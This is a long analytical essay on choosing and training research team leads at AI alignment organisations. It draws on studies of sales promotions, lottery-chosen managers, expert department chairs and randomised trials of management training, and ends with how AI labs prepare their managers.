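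The researchers measured a manager's quality much as *The Value of Bosses* did, by following workers who changed manager, but used sales instead of transactions. They also adjusted for conditions at the firm each month, so no manager got credit for a booming market. For 1,039 of the new managers, they had both this measure and a sales record from before the promotion.

Sales counted heavily towards promotion. In an average month, a worker's chance of promotion was 0.23%. Selling twice as much as a colleague at the same firm raised that chance by about a third, and being the top seller on the team added 0.66 percentage points. Sales vary so widely that doubling them moves a worker only from the 50th percentile to the 67th.

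The better sellers then made worse managers. When a new manager had sold twice as much before promotion as another, each subordinate sold about 6% less. On a team of five, the loss adds up to almost a third of one person's sales. Luck can't explain this, because in Lazear's model top sellers do worse after promotion than they did before it, but still manage better than weaker sellers would.

However, past sales explain less than 2% of the variation in measured manager quality, so plenty of star sellers managed well. The 6% figure is also not statistically significant by the usual standard. The estimate is slightly larger, and is significant, among managers who took over teams they hadn't worked on. That helps rule out that stars were inheriting their own teams at the end of a lucky streak.

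A firm that promotes a mediocre seller has probably noticed something else about her, so she may be a much better manager than the mediocre sellers it passed over. To allow for this, Benson and colleagues looked at borderline cases, people who became managers only because their firm happened to be promoting a lot of people that month. If firms chose managers only for their ability to manage, borderline managers who had been strong sellers should be as good at the job as those who had been weak ones. Subordinates' sales were about 40% below the firm's average under borderline managers from the top third of sellers, and about 85% above it under those from the bottom third. These figures are too imprecise to take literally, but if the groups were really equal, differences this large would turn up only about four times in a thousand.

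The sales software also gave firms a better clue about who would manage well, because it recorded everyone who shared credit for a sale. Workers who had shared credit with more colleagues tended to become better managers, but firms were less likely to promote them. More than 40% of workers had made all their sales alone over the past year, and these "lone wolves" were more likely to be promoted and did worse as managers. Benson and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, since the link to management quality is only marginally significant and is even weaker in the borderline comparison. People who share credit may also just have more experience with complicated products. And if firms began promoting on this basis, salespeople could start adding their friends to every order.

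To estimate the sales lost through these promotions, the researchers used sales, collaboration and time in the job to predict how well each worker would manage. They then compared the person each firm promoted with the most promising person on the same team. They estimated that subordinates would have sold about 30% more under the most promising candidate and about 12% more under the average teammate whom the firm passed over. By this estimate, the firms would have done slightly better by choosing at random.

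### Promotion as a prize

Firms couldn't simply gain the 30% by changing their promotion policy, because promotion is also a reward. Peter and Hull noticed that promoting one productive worker gives all the others an incentive. If the top seller no longer gets the manager's job, people may try less hard to be the top seller.

Benson and colleagues found that workers who had outsold a newly promoted teammate were 23 percentage points less likely to be at the firm a year later than similar workers who hadn't. Their sales also fell for about three months, though sales recovered by the sixth month among those who stayed. Firms seem to know about the trade-off between rewarding sales and choosing good managers. Those with larger teams, where a bad manager does more harm, gave sales less weight in promotions. So did those that paid a larger share of earnings as commission and therefore had less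 need to use promotion as a reward.

They conclude that firms aren't necessarily making a mistake. The policy makes sense only if its benefits at least make up for the 30% loss, and the study doesn't establish whether they do. The policy is harder to defend in sales, because salespeople already earn commission and should need less encouragement than most workers.

When an alignment team passes over a researcher for team lead, the risk that she leaves is more serious than the risk that she works less hard. Researchers can earn recognition for good work without managing anyone, and few would stop running experiments because a colleague became team lead. But a researcher with other offers might well leave, and she may be the team's best scientist.

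### Choosing managers by lottery

Weidmann and colleagues did draw lots, in a laboratory experiment at the University of Essex with 555 people, mostly students. Each team had one manager and two workers, who had eight minutes to solve numerical, spatial and analytical problems. The team's score was its result on its worst type of problem. The manager assigned the work and could see the overall score, but had to ask the workers which type was lowering it. Every manager led four randomly assigned teams, so a consistently good record couldn't be due to one helpful pair of workers.

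In about half the sessions, a lottery picked the managers. In the rest, the job went to whoever reported wanting it most on a scale from 1 to 10. Teams under these volunteers scored 0.13 standard deviations lower than teams under lottery-picked managers, or about 0.10 lower after adjusting for differences between the groups. Neither figure is clearly distinguishable from zero, so the paper's claim that volunteers perform worse is less certain than it sounds. The safer conclusion is that wanting the job does not predict being good at it.

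People keen to manage also overrated their own performance more than others did, and they tended to be extraverts and risk-takers. Among the managers who had volunteered, those who described themselves as best with people scored worst on a test of reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and they tended to manage worse too. An organisation that waits for volunteers to lead may therefore miss people who would be just as good but need to be asked.

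Among managers chosen by lottery, the best predictors of success were fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) and skill at a game about assigning workers to the tasks that suit them. Both correlations were modest, at a little over 0.2. Skill at the game also predicted how well store managers did at a South American grocery chain, but fluid intelligence did not.

Weidmann and colleagues then used the lottery group to simulate the Peter principle by picking the third of participants who were best at solving the problems alone. Picking people by their score in the assignment game instead produced significantly better managers. But this isn't a fair test of promoting experts, because the measure of management skill deliberately leaves out what managers contribute through their own ability at the problems, which an employer also benefits from. A manager one standard deviation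 better at the problems raised the team's score by 0.21 standard deviations, about the same as a manager one standard deviation better at managing.

Testing every candidate for team lead this way would be expensive, since each would need several teams of paid strangers. Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025), in *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, tried replacing the strangers with AI agents. Each of 249 people led six human teams and six teams of agents through puzzles such as why a machine had broken down. The clues were split among the leader and three followers, so the leader had to question the others and then assign probabilities to the possible answers. Leaders one standard deviation above average solved 53% of the puzzles, and those one standard deviation below solved 10%.

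People who led the agents well mostly led humans well too. The correlation between the two scores was 0.67, or 0.81 after correcting for the noise in each. When the researchers controlled for leaders' own ability at this kind of puzzle, the uncorrected correlation was still fairly strong, at 0.52. Good leaders asked more questions and had more back-and-forth with their teams, but didn't talk more overall.

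A test like this could be cheap enough for a small organisation to use, but Weidmann and colleagues have not yet checked whether it predicts success in a real job. The qualities that mattered also differed between their two experiments. Skill at reading emotions was one of the best predictors of how well people led human teams through the puzzles, with a correlation of 0.45, but it had not helped the lottery managers in the earlier study. The puzzles also differ from research because the team members already hold all the information they need between them, while on a research team it's quite possible that nobody has a crucial piece.

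### Leaders who know the work

Amanda Goodall has long argued that organisations full of experts do best under an expert, which is almost the opposite of the Peter principle. In *Highly cited leaders and the performance of research universities* (2009), she found that a university's research tends to improve some years after it appoints an accomplished scholar as president. A department head is a better comparison for a team lead, though, because a president is much further removed from the research itself.

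The working-paper version of *Do Economics Departments Improve After They Appoint a Top Scholar as Chairperson?* (Goodall, McDowell and Singell, 2017) followed departments at 58 American universities for 15 years. When an incoming chair's citations were one standard deviation higher, the department's research productivity later rose by half a standard deviation. The chair's quality-weighted publication record did not predict the department's later productivity.

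If that difference is real, it's useful, because citations are a rough measure of whether other people found the work worth building on, which is closer to research taste than a count of good publications. But the study tested a range of the chairs' characteristics and only this one was a robust predictor, which is a reason for some caution.

A successful department might find it easier to attract a famous chair. Goodall replied, according to Times Higher Education, that the study tracked changes in departments over time instead of comparing good departments with bad ones. That deals with departments that were already good, but not those that were about to improve. A university that has decided to spend heavily on economics might hire a star as chair and six promising professors in the same two years, and the chair would get credit for improvement that came from the professors.

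VoxEU's *Do we need highly cited departmental chairs* notes that university administrators quite often pick a chair whose own research has slowed down. This protects the best researchers' time, and an alignment organisation may be tempted to do the same. If Goodall is right, the harm from choosing a weaker researcher to lead outweighs the time saved.

Team members also seem to like bosses who understand their work. *Boss Competence and Worker Well-being* (Artz, Goodall and Oswald, 2017) found in surveys of American and British workers that a boss's technical competence was the strongest single predictor of job satisfaction. People who stayed in the same job also became happier when their supervisor's competence rose.

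Some of this is probably circular, because workers who like their boss will tend to call the boss competent. One of the British questions was whether the supervisor knew their own job well, and that job includes managing people. Artz and colleagues also used a more objective sign of expertise, whether the boss had risen through the ranks or had started or owned the company. Among about 6,000 young Americans, having such a boss was associated with an increase in satisfaction of 0.047 on a four-point scale. That is less than a tenth of a standard deviation, though Artz and colleagues note that being married is associated with a similar difference. Higher satisfaction is also weak evidence that the team produces better work.

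### Is research like sales?

According to Benson and colleagues, sales managers mostly plan, assign territories, set quotas and train people, so they make little use of their skill at closing deals. A research lead with four people still uses research skill every day to decide which experiments are worth running and whether a surprising result is a bug. It would therefore be surprising if better researchers made worse leads by a margin close to the one found in sales, though nobody has measured the relationship among alignment researchers.

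But "the best researcher" often means the person who produces the most, and much of that output comes from writing code quickly and working long hours on their own problem. A lead has to judge other people's problems. Someone can be very good at carrying out a project that a mentor chose and still have little idea what four other people should do next. Employers may therefore be promoting people for the wrong research skill, which is a milder form of the Peter principle. This possibility fits Goodall's finding that chairs' publication records predicted nothing.

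The candidates also differ less in research than in management, because everyone at an alignment organisation has passed a demanding hiring process that tested research, and few have had to show that they can manage. If Omar's research judgement in the table were 125 instead of 110, Ruth would be the better lead only if research judgement made up more than about 86% of the job.

So a sensible employer would set a minimum standard for research judgement, then choose among those who meet it by how well they deal with others. The standard should be high because so much depends on the lead's choice of projects. This rule combines findings from studies of salespeople, students and economics departments, and no one has tested it as a whole.

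In research, the equivalent of shared sales credits is evidence of helping colleagues. An employer can ask who people go to when they are stuck, whose comments improve other people's drafts, and who has already helped a junior colleague finish something. Benson and colleagues cite work by Alexander Oettl that measured scientists' helpfulness by how often other papers thanked them. Acknowledgements are easy to check, but they may become less reliable once people know they are being counted.

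### Ways to avoid the trap

A *dual career ladder* gives specialists their own grades, parallel to the managers' grades and with matching pay. A researcher can then rise from junior to principal scientist without managing anyone, which removes the main reason to use the lead's job as a reward. Large technology companies commonly offer engineers similar ladders. Benson and colleagues didn't study such ladders, but firms in their data that rewarded sales more directly relied less on sales when choosing managers, which is consistent with this reasoning.

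But the research ladder has to offer real status and influence. People value a manager's title partly because other employers recognise it, so the research grades need titles that other employers recognise too. If managers still make every decision about computing power and new posts, ambitious researchers will move into management to get a say. An organisation with twelve staff doesn't need a formal ladder, but it can pay its best researcher as much as its team leads and give her her own computing budget.

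A ladder doesn't help to identify who would manage well, and Lazear's model suggests that waiting often won't either. Delay gives an employer more evidence about ability but keeps some people in the wrong job. In one of his examples, where luck and ability vary equally, waiting an extra period for perfect information yields 3.004 units of output, compared with 3.000 from deciding early, a negligible gain. And if the new job needs its own skills, the employer learns nothing about those skills by watching someone in the old job for another year.

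A *trial period* in the lead's job tests how a researcher manages people. An employer might give her two people to manage for three months, with her pay and title unchanged, and agree beforehand on the date and criteria for the decision. Three months is too short to judge the research, but long enough to see whether she holds the meetings, notices when someone is stuck and gives useful feedback. The two people she manages should be able to comment in confidence. A research-manager post at a fellowship can serve as a similar trial.

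The results of a trial will be noisy. Weidmann and colleagues saw each manager with four randomly chosen teams and still describe their estimates for individual managers as "somewhat noisy". A trial lead with two easy-going colleagues will also look better than she is. A trial is better at catching obvious misfits than at ranking two decent candidates. It also lets the researcher find out whether she likes the work, which she may care about more than the employer's verdict.

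Trial promotions work only if people can go back to research. *Reversible promotion* means agreeing in advance that a lead may do so at the same pay, without anyone treating it as a failure. Universities often do this with department chairs, who serve for a few years and then return to being professors. Lazear's calculation assumes that an employer who promotes early can't reverse the decision, so making promotion reversible strengthens the case for trying people sooner. However, a lead who has spent three years managing may have fallen behind technically, especially in a field that moves as fast as AI. Shorter terms help, as does keeping a small research project while leading.

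The last option is to *split the job*, as Anthropic does in interpretability, so that one person leads the research and another manages the people. If research and management matter equally, Ruth scores 110 as sole lead and Omar 115. With Ruth directing the research and Omar managing, the team scores 130 on research and 120 on management, an average of 125. That average doesn't account for the time they spend keeping each other informed or for disagreements between them. They need to agree in advance who decides when, for example, Ruth wants to continue a project that Omar thinks is exhausting the person doing it.

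Two leads are a lot for a team of four, so the arrangement makes more sense when one people manager covers several teams. At the MATS research manager's rate, managing three teams of four would take 18 hours a week, leaving time for hiring and planning. If Artz and colleagues are right that people prefer a boss who understands their work, that manager also needs to know enough about the research to follow what the twelve people are doing.

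## What management training teaches and whether it works

An organisation that promotes someone like Ruth, whose research judgement is far better than her people management, can try to teach her to manage. Most courses for new managers cover roughly the same ground:

- In one-to-one meetings, the manager sees each person regularly and lets them raise their own problems before asking for updates.
- Delegation means handing over a result instead of a list of steps, and agreeing which decisions the person can make alone and when to check in.
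- Good feedback describes something specific that the person did and what came of it, soon after it happened.
- Goal-setting means agreeing what the person will finish, by when, and how both of them will know it's finished.
- For difficult conversations, such as one about poor work, the manager prepares the facts and an opening sentence, then listens to the other person's account before proposing anything.

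Ruth could understand the list in a minute and still say nothing when a colleague misses a third deadline. So the better courses explain a skill, demonstrate it, have people practise it, and follow up after they have tried it at work. *Mentor communication skills training* (Banerjee, Parker and colleagues, 2024) describes a course for senior cancer researchers that fits the first three steps into one three-hour online session, using a lecture, demonstration videos and role play with trained actors, but leaves no time for follow-up.

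*Leadership development* (Barends, Rousseau and colleagues, 2023), a review for the British professional body for human resources, reports that general skills such as goal-setting, appraisal and time management seem to carry over to the job best, followed by interpersonal skills such as listening and negotiating. It also reports that off-the-shelf courses from British training companies often have serious gaps in these areas, so it's worth checking the syllabus before paying.

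### Teaching someone to give feedback

*Recognizing employees' contribution to effectiveness and values* (Grill, 2025) tested a course for managers in a Swedish municipality. Each manager had six 90-minute sessions alone with a trainer, one every two weeks. The format resembles coaching, but the trainer teaches set techniques from a manual. With the trainer's help, each manager picks one to three of the manual's 11 modules, which cover subjects such as running meetings and handling criticism.

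Suppose Ruth takes this course. She and the trainer start by working out what happens before and after she gives feedback. She tells everyone "nice work", whatever they have done. This takes no effort and makes people smile, so she keeps doing it. But Lena, who is on her team, can't tell which part of her own work was useful, and spends the next week polishing a graph.

They then write down a goal. At each weekly one-to-one, Ruth will name one thing the person did and explain what difference it made to the project. She rehearses on camera, with the trainer playing Lena. She first says, "Great job on the dataset." When they watch the recording, the trainer points out that Lena still doesn't know what was great about it. Ruth tries again and says, "You found that a third of the test questions were duplicates, and without that we'd have published a wrong result."

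For homework, Ruth says something similar to the real Lena on Thursday and notes how Lena responds. The next session begins with a discussion of what happened. If Lena has started checking the other datasets too, Ruth has a reason to keep giving this kind of feedback after the course ends. The method relies on results like this because it draws on the theory that people repeat whatever gets a good response.

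Grill randomly assigned 30 managers to take the course and 29 to wait until the study ended. Their employees rated them four times over 18 months on questions such as how often the manager described how their work contributed to the organisation's objectives. The employees knew that about half the managers would take the course, but not whether their own manager would. Over the 18 months, ratings of the trained managers improved by 0.30 standard deviations more than ratings of the others. The improvement did not appear to slow after the three-month course ended, which fits the theory.

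However, the analysis covers only 20 of the 30 trained managers. Five left their jobs or dropped out, and Grill excluded another five because they had worked on other skills. All 29 untrained managers stayed in the analysis, including any who would have dropped out or chosen other skills, so the groups are no longer strictly comparable. The result is only just statistically significant. Employees may not do better work just because their managers tell them more often why it matters, and Grill didn't measure whether they did.

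### The evidence from 335 samples

*Leadership training design, delivery, and implementation* (Lacerenza, Reyes and colleagues, 2017) is the largest meta-analysis of leadership training. It pools results from earlier studies, covering 335 separate samples of employees. Lacerenza and colleagues sorted the outcomes into four levels and reported effects as δ (delta), a version of the standardised effect size that corrects for unreliable measurement and can be read much like *d*.

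| Level | What it would mean for a course on feedback | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction | Ruth thinks the course was good | 0.63 |
| Learning | She can give specific feedback in a role play | 0.73 |
| Behaviour on the job | She gives it to Lena on Thursdays | 0.82 |
| Results | The team does better work, or people stay longer | 0.72 |

These are big effects. If they are right, the average trained leader behaves better on the job than about 79% of untrained ones. The effects don't shrink further down the table, which is a little suspicious, since people forget some of what they learn and don't use all of what they remember. But different studies measured different levels, so the rows don't cover the same people. Barends and colleagues, who cover some of the same research, report that effects on learning tend to be larger than effects on performance.

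The last row also combines outcomes for the organisation with outcomes for the leaders' subordinates. According to QIC-WD's *Leadership Training* (2021), a summary of the meta-analysis for child welfare agencies, training improved the former by 25% but the latter by only 8%. The effect on subordinates matters more for a lead with four people, because the training is mostly supposed to help those four. A separate review of reviews, *How effective are organizational-level interventions in improving the psychosocial work environment*, found that programmes for leaders, including training and coaching, improved the leaders' knowledge but had contradictory results for employees' health, wellbeing and job satisfaction.

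Lacerenza and colleagues also found that courses did better when the organisers first found out what the trainees needed, when trainees practised and got feedback, and when the sessions were spread over time. Courses that people took on their own did much worse than those with an instructor. In QIC-WD's breakdown of the findings, feedback and face-to-face teaching made a difference to behaviour on the job, while longer courses and courses held at the workplace had better results for the organisation. (QIC-WD's closing advice recommends off-site courses, which contradicts its own text and looks like a slip.) Junior leaders changed their behaviour more than middle or senior ones, which is encouraging for new team leads.

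The courses being compared differ in many ways at once. An organisation that finds out what its managers need probably also hires better trainers and makes sure people attend. The evidence that each feature causes the improvement is therefore weaker than the evidence that training as a whole has some effect. Still, the features are sensible and mostly cheap, so an organisation may as well use them.

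That evidence also has problems. Lacerenza and colleagues' table of individual studies shows that more than half of them measured the same people before and after training, with no comparison group. Such studies can't separate the effect of the course from what the managers would have learned anyway. Some of the samples are tiny, including one of three people and one of four. One study of nine trainees has an effect size of 11.30, and another study has one of 8.09. For comparison, an increase in height of 11.30 standard deviations would be about 80 centimetres. Something other than training, such as a test on material that only the trainees had seen, must explain effects this large.

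The table includes many unpublished studies, some of which found that training did nothing or made people worse. Including them helps because journals favor positive results, so a meta-analysis of published studies alone would probably show even larger benefits.

Barends and colleagues updated their review in 2022, drawing on 43 studies and meta-analyses, including this one. They concluded that leadership training has a moderate positive effect. Factual knowledge fades after training, but skills and behaviour hold steady or keep improving. Managers who already use good techniques gain less. They recommended at least three days of training, repeated periodically, though they cited evidence that a short course with clear objectives may work as well. They found the financial return unclear.

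### Training factory supervisors

A garment factory can count its output, so it can test whether training supervisors changes more than their questionnaire answers. *On the Allocation and Impacts of Managerial Training* (Adhvaryu, Murathanoglu and Nyshadham, 2023) reports a randomised trial at Shahi Exports, a large Indian clothing manufacturer. The supervisors run sewing lines, assigning workers to machines, spotting bottlenecks and keeping people motivated.

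The course had 25 weekly one-hour sessions. Supervisors acted out different ways of communicating, practised giving and asking for feedback, worked through case studies of problems and planned how a team would fill an imaginary order. The designers chose these skills based on earlier research at the same company, including Adhvaryu, Nyshadham and Tamayo's *Managerial Quality and Productivity Dynamics*, which identified the habits of supervisors whose lines produced more.

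Of 1,849 supervisors, 928 got the course. Adhvaryu and colleagues measured each line's output as a percentage of a daily target adjusted for the complexity of the garment. Lines without trained supervisors reached about 56% of the target. Lines where every supervisor was in the training group did 4.1 percentage points (7.3%) better during the course and 3.3 points (5.8%) better over the following six months. The 5.8% gain is slightly larger than the one Lazear and colleagues found at a service company, where having a boss who was one standard deviation better added about 5%. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that training can improve a manager by a worthwhile amount.

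The gain peaked about four months into the course, which usually lasted around nine. Perhaps the early sessions produced most of the gain, and a shorter course would have been nearly as good. But some trained supervisors left or moved to other lines over time, which would also have reduced the measured gain.

### Who should get the training

Before the trial, Adhvaryu and colleagues asked the supervisors' bosses to rank who would benefit most from training, and told them a high ranking would improve a supervisor's chance of a place. The researchers then randomised among supervisors with similar rankings, so they could check whether the bosses were right.

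Training helped the supervisors whom bosses ranked low more than those they ranked high, the opposite of what the bosses expected. Among low-ranked supervisors, it raised output by 6.2 percentage points during the course and 6.6 points afterwards. Among high-ranked supervisors, it raised output by 1.5 points during the course, which is not clearly different from zero, and by almost nothing afterwards. The high-ranked supervisors did about as well as the others on tests of the course material, so they learned what was taught, but there was no clear increase in the clothes their lines made.

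The bosses knew who was weak. They had separately rated each supervisor's skills, and Adhvaryu and colleagues estimate that the company could have used those ratings to direct the training well. But the bosses seem to have wanted to keep supervisors from quitting, because when one quits, the boss often has to fill in, help find a replacement and train the new person. In a later survey of 50 managers at five of the factories, all said they would offer benefits such as training to keep talented supervisors. In the trial, trained supervisors were 15% less likely to quit. The reduction was 22% among those ranked high and 3% among those ranked low, though the numbers are too small to be sure that the two groups really differed.

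By the researchers' calculation, the extra output was worth many times more to the company than the lower turnover, so the bosses' recommendations served their own interests better than the company's. If Shahi had tried the course only on the people the bosses recommended, it would have concluded that the course didn't work. Two of the researchers help run a non-profit that studies this kind of programme. The team also didn't register its analysis in advance, which matters more for the results on particular groups than for the overall effect. Still, the pattern fits Barends and colleagues' finding that good managers have less to gain.

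An alignment organisation could easily make the same mistake. A director with one place on a course may give it to the lead she is most afraid of losing, who may already be the best manager there. This may be reasonable, because an experienced alignment researcher is much harder to replace than a sewing supervisor, and keeping one may be worth more than any improvement in how they manage. But the place is then a perk, and the director shouldn't expect the lead's team to do better work as a result. If she wants better management, she should send the lead whose team is struggling.

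Other studies also find that training managers improves a company's measurable results. Bianchi and Giorcelli (2019), in *Not All Management Training Is Created Equal*, studied 11,575 American firms that applied for a government training programme during the Second World War. Chance largely determined which firms got instructors, and those that did performed better. *The Effectiveness of Management Training Programs* (2023), published by the Inter-American Development Bank, pools 44 studies and finds average gains in productivity, profits and survival. However, it aims to help governments promote entrepreneurship, and a course on growing a business may have little in common with one on leading four researchers.

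### Courses for scientists

Most scientists who start a laboratory got the job by doing good research, which puts them in much the same position as new alignment leads. Vitae's *Leadership for Principal Investigators (PIs)*, guidance for researchers who head projects, says PIs are expected to set objectives, motivate staff, handle probation and appraisals, and deal with people who aren't performing well.

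EMBO, a European organisation for life scientists, runs courses lasting several days for people who lead laboratories or are about to. They teach much the same skills as a general management course, but the participants already know how labs are staffed. Universities also run their own versions. *Development and assessment of a Mentor Training Workshop Series and Certificate Program* (Cameron, Carnethon and colleagues, 2025) describes eight 90-minute workshops a year at Northwestern University, which awards a certificate to staff who attend at least six.

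Organisers usually evaluate these courses by asking the people who took them. *Leadership training in healthcare* (2025), a review of earlier reviews, found that evaluations relied mainly on participants' own reports that they were more confident and competent. Researchers checked much less often whether anything changed for the organisation or its patients. *Evidence-based medical leadership development* graded the quality of 117 studies of courses for doctors, and the median study scored 8.5 out of 18 on one scale and 3 out of 10 on another.

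Kingsley-Smith, Farrier and colleagues, in *Leadership development programmes in healthcare research*, reviewed programmes specifically for researchers. Of the 168 outcomes they sorted, 163 (97%) were positive. Hardly anything in education works that often, so the result probably reflects how people evaluate courses more than how well the courses work. The comparisons between programmes are more useful. Programmes that included coaching, mentoring or a real project were more likely to report benefits for the organisation. Those taught entirely by outsiders were less likely to, though the reviewers say this finding about outside teaching needs more research.

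### A trial with research mentors

The best test on scientists is *Training Mentors of Clinical and Translational Research Scholars* (Pfund, House and colleagues, 2014), a randomised trial of mentor training. It involved 283 mentors, each paired with a junior researcher, at 16 medical research institutions. About half the mentors took an eight-hour course, usually in four two-hour sessions. They discussed case studies on communication, setting expectations, checking that the junior researcher understands the science, working with people from different backgrounds, encouraging independence and helping with careers. These topics cover much of a team lead's work, but not hiring or performance reviews.

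The main measure was a questionnaire on which mentors rated their own skills from 1 to 7. Three months after the course, trained mentors rated themselves 0.40 points higher than before it, while untrained mentors rated themselves 0.18 points higher. The 0.22-point difference is statistically significant but small, and it may be inflated because the trained mentors had spent eight hours on the course and presumably hoped it had helped.

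The junior researchers are better judges, since 93% of them still didn't know at the end whether their mentor had taken the course. They used the same questionnaire, and the change in their ratings did not differ significantly between the two groups.

Pfund and colleagues also asked everyone to look back and re-rate the mentor's skills at the start of the study. On this measure, junior researchers with trained mentors reported an improvement of 0.35 points, compared with 0.16 for the others, a significant difference. A good reason to ask this way is that someone who has never had a good mentor may give a mediocre one a 6, then realise a few months later that it should have been a 4. But people also adjust their memories to fit a belief that things have improved, and measuring the same change in two ways gives researchers two chances to find an effect.

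The interviews are more persuasive. Among junior researchers with trained mentors, 44% described two or more improvements in their mentor's behavior, compared with 24% of those with untrained mentors. But 57% of those with untrained mentors noticed at least one improvement, so people who are asked about changes will generally report some. Overall, the course probably changed what some mentors did, but not enough for the people they supervised to notice reliably. The trial was too short to measure whether the junior researchers published more or won more grants.

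The mentors were also volunteers. Pfund and colleagues approached 1,261 people, and most of those who didn't take part never replied. The people who didn't reply may have needed the course more than those who signed up.

### How much would a lead learn anyway?

Training can save a new lead at most the time it would take to learn on the job. A nine-month course is mostly wasted on someone who would be a decent manager after six weeks of managing, but even a mediocre course might be worthwhile for someone who would need three years.

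In a survey by Adhvaryu and colleagues, 72% of factory managers said a new supervisor takes a week to learn the necessary skills, 24% said two or three weeks, and 4% said a month or more. If they are right, a course could do almost nothing to speed up that learning.

But the supervisors in the trial had been doing the job for five years on average, and training still raised their lines' output. The managers were probably thinking of what a supervisor needs to know to keep a line running, which people pick up quickly. Supervisors may never pick up other skills, because nothing at work teaches them. A supervisor who shouts at people gets a result within seconds and may never find out that asking what was wrong would have fixed the machine. Research leads are likely to have the same problem, with even slower feedback. The managers in Grill's trial averaged about seven and a half years of experience,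 and the mentors in Pfund and colleagues' trial averaged 15, so those courses were also adding to long experience.

The untrained mentors' self-ratings rose by 0.18 points, compared with 0.40 for the trained mentors, which gives a rough idea of how much people improve without a course. In a study with no comparison group, the whole 0.40 would have looked like the effect of the course, making it seem nearly twice as effective as it was. Some of the 0.18 may have come from the interviews, which could have made the mentors think about their mentoring. But these mentors were experienced, and new leads should improve faster on their own, so before-and-after studies are likely to overstate the benefit of courses for new managers even more.

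None of these trials focused on people in their first months of managing. New managers may well benefit more than the trial participants did, since they have more to learn and the meta-analysis found that junior leaders changed their behaviour most. But a lead who has never had to tell anyone that their work isn't good enough may not see the point of the session on difficult conversations. Spreading the sessions over the first few months would help, because by the third one she will probably know someone she needs to have that conversation with.

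None of these studies set a standard of competence and timed how long trained and untrained managers took to reach it. Grill came closest, with four measurements over 18 months, but these show whether the two groups diverged, not when managers became competent. Adhvaryu and colleagues have daily output for each line, which would suit a study of new supervisors well, but they used it to measure the size of the gain. The earlier factory study by Adhvaryu, Nyshadham and Tamayo measures learning by doing, but for a whole production line rather than the person in charge. Pfund and colleagues followed up once. Lacerenza and colleagues' effect sizes measure how much people changed, and a course can have a large effect yet save managers less than a month of learning if untrained managers catch up soon afterwards.

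## How AI labs and safety organisations prepare their own managers

The trials of management training took place at a clothing company, a Swedish municipality and medical research institutions. AI labs may offer their new leads similar training, but companies generally don't publish details of their internal training, so outsiders mostly see job advertisements and the occasional post by a manager. Advertisements describe only what an employer wants and promises, so they can't prove that a training programme exists.

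Anthropic has held at least one session for managers, a "management roundtable" that Ben Kuhn gave about the mistakes he made when he was new to the job. He later turned it into a post, but he doesn't say how often the company runs such sessions or whether new leads have to attend.

In *Research Manager* (2025), an advertisement for a post on its alignment team, the UK AI Security Institute promises mentorship and coaching from the research lead and other research directors, such as Geoffrey Irving and Yarin Gal. Coaching by particular senior people depends on their staying. About a year later, Irving, who led the alignment team's research, wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that he would soon leave to start a nonprofit, though he would stay on as an adviser.

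None of this establishes what OpenAI, Google DeepMind or nonprofits such as Redwood Research, Apollo Research, METR and FAR.AI do for new leads.

### Help from a more experienced manager

Kuhn switched between engineering and management three times before staying in management. As a new manager, he couldn't tell whether anything he did was useful. Sometimes a person told him three weeks later that his advice had helped, but more often he never found out. He gradually got better at judging this over his first year. That is much longer than the week or so that the factory managers thought a new supervisor needs, though they presumably had something different in mind.

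Much of the help Kuhn describes came from his own manager, who pointed out good effects he had missed and coached him through his first few difficult situations, such as giving tough feedback or letting someone go. When Kuhn had too much to do, he wrote it all down and the two of them ranked the list. They drew a line where his time would run out, then delegated or dropped everything below it. A course can teach this method, but the trainer won't know which commitments a lead can safely drop.

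Kuhn also had trouble giving up programming. With only a few people to manage, he had spare time, but he spent it thinking about software design because that was more fun than awkward problems with people. He eventually let himself program only when nobody else cared when the work would be finished. A research lead could apply the same rule to her own experiments, keeping a small side project but not taking on the experiment that three colleagues need by Friday.

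Kuhn recommends asking people direct, specific questions. "Was that meeting useful?" gets more answers than a general request for feedback. One reader, a junior hospital employee, replied that this fails when the boss has too much power. The reader's boss does ask, but the reader answers so gently that the criticism hides how serious the problem is. As a partial solution, Kuhn's post suggests that the lead's own manager meet the team members without the lead, though an organisation of eight people may have nobody to do that.

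This is one engineer's account, written in hindsight, but Kuhn says he has seen many other new managers struggle in similar ways. He also thinks most companies support new individual contributors (staff who manage nobody) much better than they support new managers. Most of his remedies depend on a senior person with spare time, and the organisations MATS interviewed were short of such people.

### Sharing the job between two or three people

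Some organisations give the lead less to learn by having someone else share the work. Nanda handles both research and people management at DeepMind, and Draganov began by doing both at Arcadia Impact. But in *Learnings from starting an AI safety research team*, Arcadia describes the programme manager it wants as a senior generalist who will help build and run the team.

On Anthropic's interpretability teams, a technical lead by default leads engineering and research, and a team manager leads project and people management, according to *Team Manager, Interpretability*, an earlier job advertisement than the one for a research manager. Anthropic believes that leading all four on a larger team is too much for one person to sustain, though the company says other ways of dividing the work have also succeeded.

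The manager's role seems to have become more technical. The earlier advertisement listed a year of technical experience as a bonus and did not make the manager primarily responsible for research direction. In the later one, Anthropic asks for a background in machine learning or a related field and expects the manager to keep up a deep understanding of the team's work. Anthropic doesn't give a reason for the change. Managers without that background may have struggled to set priorities, or the company may simply have been able to be more selective. It had no such posts open when it published the later version.

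At the AI Security Institute, the research manager works inside the alignment team, managing and recruiting complexity theorists, game theorists and machine-learning researchers, while someone else leads the research. The institute asks for broad knowledge of alignment and depth in some part of it, which makes sense when the research lead has other duties. By 2026, according to Irving, alignment took up only about a fifth of his technical advising, and he divided the rest among most of the institute's research teams. Researchers who got stuck would therefore often have needed help from someone else. The institute's *Strategy & Operations Manager* advertises another post on the same team.

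*Ingredients for creating disruptive research teams* offers some support for sharing a team lead's work. It concludes that leaders of unusually innovative teams almost always need expertise in the research, and that a second, administrative leader seems to help some teams. But the second leader secures resources and handles outside relationships, so the finding provides little evidence on whether to hand over one-to-ones and performance reviews.

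A second manager also costs a second salary. Anthropic offered $320,000 to $485,000 in the earlier advertisement, and the institute offered £105,000 to £145,000. Both wanted people who had managed before. Splitting the job therefore gives a team an experienced manager straight away, which no course can do, but it doesn't train new ones. The research lead may learn less about managing than if she had run the team alone, which becomes a problem if the other manager leaves.

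### How closely to direct a junior's project

Suppose a lead asks Lena, a new team member, to plan an experiment. The lead could write the plan herself, check Lena's draft every day, or leave Lena alone for two weeks. New leads face this choice constantly, and the advice they get seems to conflict.

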